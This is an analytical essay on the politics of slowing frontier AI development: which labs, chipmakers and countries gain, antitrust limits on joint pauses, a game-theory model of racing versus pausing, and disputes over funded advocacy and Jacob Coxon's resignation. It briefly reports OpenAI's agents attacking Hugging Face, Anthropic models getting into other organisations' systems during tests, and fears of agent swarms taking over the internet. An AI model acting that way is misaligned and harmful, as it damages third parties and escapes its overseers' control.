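Safety rules can favour one company by costing it less than its competitors. A slowdown can do so even if it costs everyone the same, because it may widen or narrow the leader's lead. Critics disagree about who would gain, often because they are talking about different policies. Some say that the leading labs want a slowdown so they can stay in front. Others say that labs further back want time to catch up, or that only China would gain.

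Suppose one lab is six months ahead of its only rival.

- If both stop all work for six months, the leader is still six months ahead when they start again.
- If both work at half speed, the rival needs a year to reach the point where the leader is now, so the lead grows to a year.
- If the government forbids only systems more advanced than the leader's current one, the rival keeps working and draws level after six months.
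- If the leader stops by itself, the rival draws level after six months and then overtakes it.

"Slowdown" can mean a general halt to AI development, a limit on its pace, or a cap on the most advanced systems. A leading developer that wanted to protect its position would ask for a halt or a limit on pace, while a rival would ask for a cap on the most advanced systems.

### Who is supposed to benefit

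Critics on the left and the right have accused the leading AI labs of wanting to stay ahead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* allows that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions, but mostly repeats the argument that compliance costs would shut out newcomers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks Anthropic shouldn't set the pace because it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, adds that requiring a certificate for every new level of capability may keep the labs in the order they were in when the rule began.

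The opposite view is that a slowdown helps whoever is behind. In September 2026, Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* told investors that slower development could save Anthropic some of the billions it spends on training, but might also let rivals narrow its lead.

If labs spent less on training, chipmakers and data-centre builders would earn less. They would keep some sales, since labs also need chips to serve existing customers, but their opposition to a slowdown is unsurprising. The New Indian Express reports that the heads of Nvidia, Meta and SpaceXAI (as Musk's xAI is now also called) stopped a proposed self-regulator for the industry in August 2026 by telephoning Trump. They objected that it would entrench the top three labs. That is a reasonable worry for Meta and SpaceXAI, which compete with those labs, but Nvidia sells chips to labs of every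 rank and has a simpler reason to dislike anything that might slow them all.

Safety organisations could also gain, because somebody would have to check that labs were complying with a slowdown. Sacks has accused METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, of being too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. The American Conservative repeats the charge, though it notes that METR says it takes no money from AI companies. If that is true, METR gains access and influence rather than fees. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

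### Musk and the pause letter

Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023, around the time he founded xAI. The letter proposed pausing only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, so a new company could have hired staff, bought chips and trained models up to that level while OpenAI paused. The policy suited Musk's commercial interests, and it is fair to be suspicious of his reasons for signing.

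It is much harder to show that this was why he signed. Six months is a short time to build a frontier lab from nothing. Musk did not write the letter, and probably few of the other signatories were planning to compete with OpenAI. The letter also did not give him any extra time. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observes that no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. If Musk expected this, he can't have been counting on the pause to help him catch up.

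His more recent statements also suit a company that is behind. He endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. xAI could then keep developing its models while the leaders held back their best products. But someone who sincerely feared AI and doubted that anyone would stop might say the same thing.

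### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet.

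His plan, published on 12 September, has three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, much as some banks have supervisors on site. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. The New Indian Express describes four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

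Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting". His proposal comes closest to the slowdown in the example where everyone works at half speed, which would lengthen the leader's lead. He also wrote that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That quotation is very useful to accusers, but any chief executive who wanted his competitors and his government to agree to a slowdown would have to promise them something similar.

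One of Amodei's later proposals would slow the leading AI company. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the sequel he published in November, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new model that advances the frontier help build future ones. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If the law covered only models that advance the frontier, it would delay the leader but not a company catching up. Much would depend on how Congress defined the frontier, and the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure it.

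Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. In July he had already said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support. However, Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and none of the three said how much slower development should be. Leading and trailing companies could all agree with Amodei because he had not yet made them choose between a speed limit and a cap.

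Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied the next day with the advice to "go ahead", in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. He added that they had selfish reasons to do so, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a serious cyberattack could expose the companies to huge lawsuits. If they insisted on regulation first, he said, he would see it as another attempt at regulatory capture.

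Sacks was right that a lab needs no permission to slow down by itself. But Anthropic had already explained in June that it thought this would achieve little, because a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is", as Felstead quotes it. Lawsuits and customers don't solve the problem either. Courts can award damages only after the harm. And as The New Indian Express notes, the agents in the Hugging Face attack harmed third parties, whose losses don't affect what OpenAI's customers are willing to pay.

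Sacks also suspected that the labs wanted government approval to replace their liability for dangerous products. But Amodei writes in his November essay, as quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws than Congress does. Someone trying to shield his company from lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for either.

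Anthropic has since partly done what Sacks demanded. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Anthropic's decision to slow down while Google continued is the best evidence against the idea that it only wants slowdowns that bind its competitors too. But outsiders can't verify that training would otherwise have begun in November, and, as with Mythos, a shortage of computing power may be part of the reason for the delay.

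### Would an agreement between labs be a cartel?

When all the sellers in a market agree to produce less, they can cut their costs without losing customers to one another. AI labs could profit in this way if they agreed to train new models less often and people kept paying for the old ones. The agreement could be profitable even if it shut out no newcomers, and the labs could describe it as a safety measure.

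Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause in AI development could easily count as an agreement to limit output. Even if a court weighed the reasons, it might not accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers once argued that competing on price would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the purpose of the act.

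The legal risk depends on how the pause works. A lab that pauses on its own faces little risk because it has agreed to nothing. A formal agreement to pause together is the riskiest arrangement. Alternatively, each lab could sign a contract with the same auditor, who would tell them all to pause if any lab's model failed a test. This would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. Binding promises and penalties for cheating would make a pause credible, but they are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. A lab that wrongly judged its arrangement to be legal could face years of litigation and triple damages.

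When Sacks told the labs to "stop pretending" that antitrust law was in their way, he was right about a lab slowing down alone but probably wrong about labs agreeing to slow down together. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". One way to test that claim is to offer the labs a slowdown without the exemption. Felstead notes that if Congress required labs to stop at certain levels of capability, they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring, and the antitrust problem would largely disappear. In his September essay, Amodei called regulation of all the American frontier labs the most effective method of pacing, and in November he asked Congress for it. His request makes it less plausible that he wants a cartel, although a law can still be written to suit the companies it regulates.

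### A gift to China or a plot against it

On 14 September, Sacks told CBS News that "if we just pause all development", China "will race ahead". The day before, he had told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. The statements are compatible, since slowing two labs is not the same as pausing all development, but he didn't say how much the labs could slow down before China benefited.

In November, Amodei estimated that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American lab copied Anthropic's six-week delay and China carried on, the United States would lose between a tenth and a quarter of its lead. But in September Amodei had written about the good "an extra year or two" could do, and a delay that long would use up the whole lead. The objection about China is therefore strong only against a long delay that China doesn't join.

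Amodei's answer is to hold China back at the same time. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop the theft and unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) of American models. This fits Anthropic's statements elsewhere that democracies must lead in AI and that their advantage rests on computing power. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might develop advanced AI first.

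Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the same plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony. Sacks worried about what would happen if America slowed and China didn't, while the Global Times objected to the measures meant to prevent that. Which is closer to the truth depends mostly on whether the export controls work.

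A slowdown in America might also slow China directly. mtslive, in *America First*, suggests foreign open models depend partly on American progress, but says this is speculation. thezvi, who wants much more restraint than Amodei does, thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei says and that there are other ways to manage the problem.

A longer American lead in AI isn't always a gain. Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that if rival governments came to believe that American AI threatened their survival, they might start a war to stop it. Patell and Guest propose ways for the United States to reassure its rivals, not a slowdown.

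### When a moratorium would serve a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to challenge the assumption that a country always does better by racing. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

Their model has two states, one of them possibly ahead, that could both build superintelligence. Each chooses to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it does. A state that pauses can still win, only more slowly and with no risk at all. A safe win is worth 1. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all). If whoever wins loses control of its AI, both states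 suffer a cost *C*. A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

where *s* is the state's own level of safety and *r* is its rival's. Safety is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Suppose two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A safe win has a value of 1, and losing control is *C* times as bad as a safe win is good. If both states pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, for an expected value of 0.5. If one secretly races instead, its chance of winning rises to 82% under the paper's formulas. With the 15% risk of losing control, the expected value of cheating is 0.69 − 0.12*C*. Cheating is therefore better than pausing only if *C* is below about 1.6.

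When *C* is below 1.6, both states race, which the researchers call Preemption. Between 1.6 and roughly 8.9, neither state wants to cheat on a joint pause, but each will still race if it expects the other to. The researchers call this Trust, and here inspections or diplomacy could decide the outcome. Above roughly 8.9, each state prefers to pause whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. If the winner's advantage is only 0.7, or if uncertainty doubles, the states can sustain a joint pause once *C* reaches about 0.8.

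In the remaining situation, Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused, and *C* is 2. The leader has little to gain by taking risks, but the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing. The New Indian Express argues that Amodei's plan puts the United States and China in this position, and that China would stop only if Beijing feared catastrophe more, not because it was short of chips. The model supports this, since a wider gap makes the laggard less willing to pause. But a wider gap also makes the laggard less likely to win, which is the purpose of the export controls.

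Inspections would be harder than they were for nuclear weapons. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. According to the column, a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks from outside like one where a model is answering users' questions.

The result also depends heavily on the 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues based it on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which at least 38% put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. They acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. If a state thought it could get the same extra speed for a 1% risk, *C* would have to reach almost 38, instead of 1.6, before that state would keep to a joint pause. The assumption that pausing removes the risk completely is also generous.

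Governments act on the risk they perceive, so a president who considers loss of control a hoax will race even if the actual danger is enormous. The researchers argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, citing mainly open letters, polls and summits from 2023 and 2024. Trump's posts in September 2026 suggest otherwise, at least for one of the two states that matter most. In the model, a country could stop out of pure self-interest, but whether the United States should stop depends on how dangerous AI is, which the two sides dispute.

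The table leaves aside everyone's interest in avoiding a catastrophe and considers only money, influence and position in the race.

| Actor | Everyone halts | Only the most advanced systems are capped | Only the US slows | Stated position | Against its interest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keeps its lead, saves on training | Loses its lead | Loses ground to China | Slow down, but no full pause; restrict chips to China | Partly: its own delay and the proposed waiting period could cost it its lead |
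| OpenAI | Keeps its lead, saves on training | Loses its lead | Loses ground to China | Agrees with pacing, names no rate | Unclear until it names one |
| xAI | Stays behind | Catches up | Loses ground to China | Supports Amodei; opposed the self-regulator | No |
| Meta | Stays behind | Catches up | Loses ground to China | Opposed the self-regulator | No |
| Nvidia and data-centre builders | Lose sales | Lose some sales | Lose American sales | Nvidia opposed the self-regulator | No |
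| Safety organisations | Gain influence | Gain influence | Gain influence | The Future of Life Institute wants superintelligence banned until it is safe | No |
| China | Stays behind | Catches up | Gains | State media call Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back | Yes, if only the US slows; no, if export controls come with it |
| US government | Keeps its lead, loses some growth | Loses its lead | Loses its lead | Trump rejects a slowdown | No |

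## Is there an organised, funded campaign behind the warnings?

An organised, funded campaign for AI rules exists, and most of what we know about it comes from groups that act under their own names. Safety organisations would gain influence from almost any slowdown, and a few rich donors fund many of them. The same donors' money reaches researchers who study AI risk, groups that lobby over it and, at least once, a person who made headlines by warning about it. Some critics conclude that the donors staged the alarm of September 2026. It is less clear whether anyone concealed part of the campaign, and that dispute has mostly been about one man's resignation.

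### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is probably the largest funder of work on AI risk. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose foundation is Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving publishes its grants in an online database. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as Stan reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Redwood is one of the two organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

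Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which publishes its grants too. According to The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, Redwood has also taken money from that fund, the Future of Life Institute and Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Most of the Future of Life Institute's money comes from a single gift. Politico reported in 2024 that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it coins valued at about $665 million in 2021.

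The money is concentrated, though it doesn't all come from one person. This matters even if no donor tells researchers what to write. Funders who think AI may cause a catastrophe will tend to support people who agree with them, and a researcher who decides the danger is small may find the next grant harder to get. Even if everyone in such a field were sincere, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks, because people who disagreed would have gone to work on something else. I think this is the best argument against the funders, though critics don't make it often. It doesn't explain the concern of people like Hinton, whose reputation is much older than any of these grants.

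Much more money may be on the way. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Semafor in September that AI fortunes could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public as planned. His estimate covered gifts to all causes, not just AI safety. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on what those companies are worth.

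Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic, and critics take this as a sign that the groups the two men fund work for the company. If they did, we would expect them to treat Anthropic leniently. But Encode AI, an advocacy group that Tallinn's fund supports, helped organise a letter in July 2026 asking the government to slow down all the frontier labs, including Anthropic.

### Fellows in Congress and a letter about foreigners

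In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told him that the network was steering Congress's attention towards remote dangers and towards licensing rules that would suit the leading labs.

The worry is reasonable, since an office that gets a free expert may forget who pays the expert. Horizon says that the offices choose and supervise the fellows and that it does not direct their work. Outside groups have also paid for congressional fellows for decades. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association. Both stories are good evidence that donors wanted influence,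 but showing capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard would require finding a bill that a fellow had changed to serve a donor's interest.

In November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas raised a different suspicion, that Europeans were trying to shape American AI policy. In a letter to Merrick Garland, then the attorney general, he singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit. He suggested that it might have broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign principal to register with the government. Cruz was asking for an inquiry, so his letter is not evidence that anyone broke the law. His complaint was also a little odd, because one of the centre's main funders, Open Philanthropy, is American.

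### Advertisements and paid video makers

The Future of Life Institute announced a campaign called Protect What's Human on 9 February 2026, with an initial budget of up to $8 million. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means "Who is making us anxious about AI", reports that the first money went to Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. This included $1.2 million for advertising in North Carolina on local television, streaming services and social media.

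The campaign also recruits people to make videos, and they don't need many followers. People First, the public relations firm that runs this part, looks for construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans. Its recruitment page repeatedly mentions hard work, family, faith and freedom. Recruits follow a common framework, revise their videos if asked, and are paid 10 to 15 working days later.

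Huxiu sees this as buying public opinion. That description fits the recruitment fairly well, because the firm wants people who look like ordinary Americans and pays them to deliver a message. But the advertisements are hardly about extinction. The two main ones show children on bicycles, a young man with a guitar, farmers and carpenters, and end on the idea that human hands built America. The campaign's best-known spokeswoman is Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. If the institute wanted to manufacture fear of a machine takeover, it probably wouldn't have spent $8 million this way. The campaign doesn't fit the accusation of deflection either, because the death of Garcia's son is a present harm.

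There is still something uncomfortable about using a mother's grief in a funded lobbying effort. Few people will challenge Garcia the way experts challenge one another's forecasts. The commentary makes this point without suggesting that she is insincere or that anyone told her what to say.

The evidence about the Center for AI Safety is thinner. In June 2026 it advertised for a social media manager in San Francisco, at $120,000 to $160,000 a year, and described public understanding as the biggest single obstacle to AI safety. The new employee would "build the amplifier network" by contacting video makers and "clippers", who cut long videos into short ones. Huxiu infers from this an industrial process with targets, delivery dates and people planted in the comments. One job advertisement is weak evidence for all of that. It shows that the center wanted other people to spread its material, but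 not whether it paid them, how much, or whether they told their viewers.

The most worrying of these stories comes from Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a large audience for her science videos. On 5 September 2026, three days before Coxon resigned, she said that a lobbying firm had offered her a high fee to warn that AI was about to destroy humanity. The firm would not name its client. It had already written the script, chosen the papers she should cite and decided how frightened she should look. She refused. She also said that other people pay for cheerful videos about AI, and that viewers seldom learn about either kind of deal.

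Hossenfelder described something that happened to her, which is better evidence than most of what the accusers offer. The fact that a video about a secret offer attracts viewers is no reason to think she made it up. But nobody knows who the client was, so the offer isn't evidence against the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety or any other named group. We also can't tell from one refusal how many people accepted.

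### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon is a 27-year-old British researcher who studied mathematics. He spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), the thread had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Twenty-seven members of Congress reposted it.

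He had also given an interview to *The Wall Street Journal*. According to a Greek summary of it, Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he moved to Anthropic this year because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere. But he said he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down together.

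Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

Suspicion started almost at once. On 9 September Musk wrote that the affair "seems like a setup" and then called it a psyop, but three days later he endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, saw it as the start of a well-funded publicity campaign to help Democrats regulate AI. Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026) translates a podcast discussion with the fullest version of the charge.

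The accusation rests on a few facts. Coxon's account was less than a week old and had no followers. The *Journal* published its interview 18 minutes before he posted. Within 15 minutes of the first post, three well-known advocates had shared it: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The podcast speaker said that Tallinn funds all three groups. Townhall (2026) adds that the fourteenth person to share it was Max Nadeau, who works on AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, and that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022.

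The interview shows only that Coxon spoke to a reporter before he resigned publicly. Journalists often get a story early if they promise to hold it until an agreed time, and someone at the newspaper may have published it too soon. A researcher who quits Anthropic and says that his industry may kill everyone is an obvious story for a business newspaper, though the speaker thought it suspicious that the *Journal* would cover a junior employee.

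The early reposts are better evidence, because people don't normally find an account with no followers within 15 minutes. Some of the reposters may have read the *Journal* and looked for the account, but Coxon gave a simpler explanation. Huxiu, citing an interview with CNN, reports that he worked on the wording with several friends in a shared document and asked people in advance to give the thread an initial boost. He said he had not expected it to spread so far.

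Coxon had planned his resignation and its announcement, and the plan included help from friends. That makes an answer he had given on Fox News awkward. When Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with any third parties on going public, he said, "Not at all." He may have taken "third parties" to mean organisations rather than friends. But if any of the friends worked for an advocacy group, most viewers would have wanted to know.

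Pirate Wires, a technology publication, raised a more serious challenge on 24 September in a post that SmokingJoe (2026) copied to a conservative forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. The post cites unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm called DEY. was booking Coxon's interviews. The firm represents many prominent people who warn about AI. One source, supposedly with direct knowledge, said that DEY. had also arranged in advance for Nate Soares, who runs a nonprofit that warns of extinction, to give interviews timed to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

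If Coxon hired DEY. after the Baier interview, his denial could have been true when he gave it, and he may well have needed someone to handle calls after his thread reached 100 million people. If the firm was arranging Soares's appearances before 8 September, it knew what was coming, and the denial looks much worse. The claim that it was arranging them by then depends on a single unnamed source, and Pirate Wires did not establish who was paying the firm.

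Professional help would not make the warning false. Frances Haugen, who exposed Facebook's internal research in 2021, had a public relations firm and support from organisations funded by Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. Facebook's defenders brought this up, but the documents she had copied were real regardless of who paid for her publicity. Coxon has no such documents, and the podcast speaker fairly complained that he had revealed no data or reports. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. "Whistleblower" is therefore the wrong word for him. He is offering his judgement rather than evidence, so his candour matters more than Haugen's did.

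Money is the weakest part of the case against him. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up far more than a salary. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns equity in OpenAI, but he had just accused that company of gambling with people's lives. The $20,000 scholarship is a modest sum to a pretraining researcher, and he received it four years earlier. It suggests that he already associated with people who worried about AI in 2022, which makes it more likely that he is sincere.

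| Claim about Coxon | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The *Journal* had the story before he posted | Documented | It published 18 minutes earlier |
| Friends helped with the wording and the first reposts | Reported as his own account | CNN, cited by Huxiu |
| Good Ventures gave him a scholarship in 2022 | Reported | Townhall |
| He worked at Anthropic for four months | Disputed | His own account; critics claim less than two |
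| A public relations firm booked his interviews | Reported, hard to square with his denial | Pirate Wires' unnamed sources |
| The firm was involved before he resigned | Unconfirmed | One unnamed source |
| A donor or advocacy group paid for the launch | Inferred | The reposters' funding |

### The Stanford Review's investigation

The Stanford Review makes a much larger claim, in which Coxon is only one episode. It argues that effective altruists carried out a "premeditated" effort to win support for a government-mandated slowdown and used the Hugging Face attack to do it.

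They build the case from a sequence of events. OpenAI and Hugging Face described the attack on 21 July. Two days later, two members of Congress who had both received donations from Anthropic introduced AI bills. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, with help from the nonprofits Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards. METR and Redwood published a 91-page report on the attack on 26 August. Coxon resigned two weeks later, and Amodei published his essay on 12 September.

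The writers look for ties to effective altruism at each step. Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an account on the movement's online forum since 2015, spoke at one of its conferences in 2016 and later worked for a charity that had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, started an effective altruism society at Exeter in 2015. Paul Christiano, who once led METR's parent organisation, used to share a house with Amodei. The writers also mention whom Redwood's founder used to date.

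Much of this is probably accurate, and some of it is useful. A reader of the METR and Redwood report should know that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, just as a reader of a drug trial should know who paid for the trial. But the writers make mistakes. They say that Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, whose chief executive is Anthony Aguirre. They call the Hugging Face attack a "standalone" incident, although Anthropic's models had also got into other organisations' systems during tests. And they count Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, as part of the network because he worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which exists to promote technological progress and so would be an unlikely place to recruit people for a slowdown.

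The bigger problem is the word "premeditated". Nobody claims that effective altruists made OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself chose the investigators. After the attack, groups that had wanted limits on AI for years took the opportunity to write a letter, talk to politicians and publish a report, all within about five weeks. A secret plan would have produced the same sequence, so the sequence doesn't show whether there was one. A memo from June or a donor's instructions to several groups at once would be evidence of a plan, but the writers have neither. The only advance planning anyone has documented is what Coxon and his friends did before he posted, and the letter's organisers put their names on it.

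An Issues & Insights editorial offers even less evidence. *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?* (Welborn, 2026) reprints its opening, which argues that nothing becomes a hot topic unless somebody is behind it, so the panic "can't be organic". By that reasoning, no public reaction is ever genuine. The editorial also lists older warnings, including one from Stephen Hawking twelve years earlier and a passage from the 1965 novel *Dune*. They are good evidence that people worried about intelligent machines before any of these donors had money to spend.

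### How many ties should we expect?

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the people who work on AI risk have some tie to effective altruism. If eight of them were chosen at random, the chance that at least one had a tie would be about 99.9% (1 − 0.4⁸). An investigator who checked eight participants for a connection would therefore almost always find one, whether or not there was a campaign.

She needs a base rate, meaning the share of people in the field who have such ties anyway. If it is 60%, about five of the eight should have one. Now suppose that a secret campaign would rely on insiders, so that 90% of its participants had ties. Each of the eight who has a tie then multiplies the odds of a campaign by 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), and each who doesn't divides them by four (0.1 ÷ 0.4). If all eight have ties, the odds rise about 26-fold. If only six do, it would look damning in a newspaper, but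 the odds of a campaign would fall slightly, to about 0.7 times what they were (1.5⁶ × 0.25²).

The calculation works only if she picks the eight people before she knows about their ties, and also counts those who have none. The Stanford Review did not do this. More than a thousand lab employees signed the July letter, but the Review traced the connections of the people who ran the two nonprofits. Townhall similarly names three early reposters and the fourteenth, and leaves out the others.

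The base rate also rises with each kind of tie counted. A forum account, a conference talk, a former employer, a grant, a housemate and an ex-partner make six kinds. If each applied independently to one person in five, 74% of people would have at least one. In reality the ties overlap, so the figure would be lower, but still high in a field this small.

Nobody seems to have measured how common ties to effective altruism are among employees of the frontier labs. They are probably not rare, since Forlini reports that the danger of AI is part of what drew many effective altruists to the labs. One could estimate the rate by comparing employees who signed the July letter with colleagues in similar jobs who didn't. If signers were no more likely to have ties, the ties wouldn't explain who signed. If signers were much more likely to have them, the movement may have organised them, or people who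 already feared AI may have joined the movement and later signed the letter for the same reason.

Some of the ties are evidence against a hoax. Barnes has had an account on the effective altruism forum since 2014, years before ChatGPT or Anthropic existed, so she is unlikely to have invented her concern to exploit the events of 2026.

Applied to the people who use it, this method would also suggest an organised campaign. Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel helped found the Stanford Review in 1987. Sacks and Joe Lonsdale, another Palantir co-founder, both edited it as students. Lonsdale has backed a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules, and Sacks has spent a year accusing Anthropic of fearmongering. An investigator could draw a convincing diagram of these connections, but it wouldn't show that anyone told the student journalists what to write.

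### Advocacy, hidden sponsorship or astroturfing?

In ordinary advocacy, people argue for something under their own names, using their own or their donors' money. The July letter and the Future of Life Institute's television advertisements are examples. Both were organised, and the institute's advertising was expensive, but anyone could find out who was behind them. METR's history within effective altruism is also public, which is how the student journalists found it.

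Sponsorship is hidden when someone is paid to express a view and doesn't tell the audience. The offer Hossenfelder described would have led to hidden sponsorship if she had accepted it and not disclosed the payment. Whether the videos People First commissions count depends on whether the people in them say they were paid. The institute's name is on its own announcement, but that doesn't inform viewers who see only a video of a carpenter talking about his family. Hidden sponsorship deserves more attention than Coxon's reposts because it could involve far more people, and groups that oppose AI rules buy videos in much the same way.

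Astroturfing goes further and fakes a popular movement. Nobody has shown that this happened with the September warnings. The charge would be strongest against a campaign that paid many apparently unconnected people and told them to hide the payments. Hossenfelder's account is a reason to look for such a campaign.

Coxon's case falls somewhere between advocacy and hidden sponsorship. He signed his own name to the thread, and no evidence suggests that anyone paid him to resign. But he presented the thread as his own work and reportedly had more help than he admitted on television. If he hired DEY. himself once the calls started coming in, he is an advocate with a publicist. If an advocacy group hired the firm beforehand, the public saw a sponsored launch without knowing it. DEY.'s contract would probably settle which happened, since it should name the client and give a date.

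## Is there an organised, funded campaign behind the accusation?

Opponents of AI rules also pay for publicity, sometimes anonymously. Their largest political network spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections, and a nonprofit in that network paid influencers to praise American AI. But most of the documented spending went to electing candidates, opposing regulation or promoting American technology. It is much less clear that anyone paid for the accusation that people who warn about AI are lying or staging a campaign.

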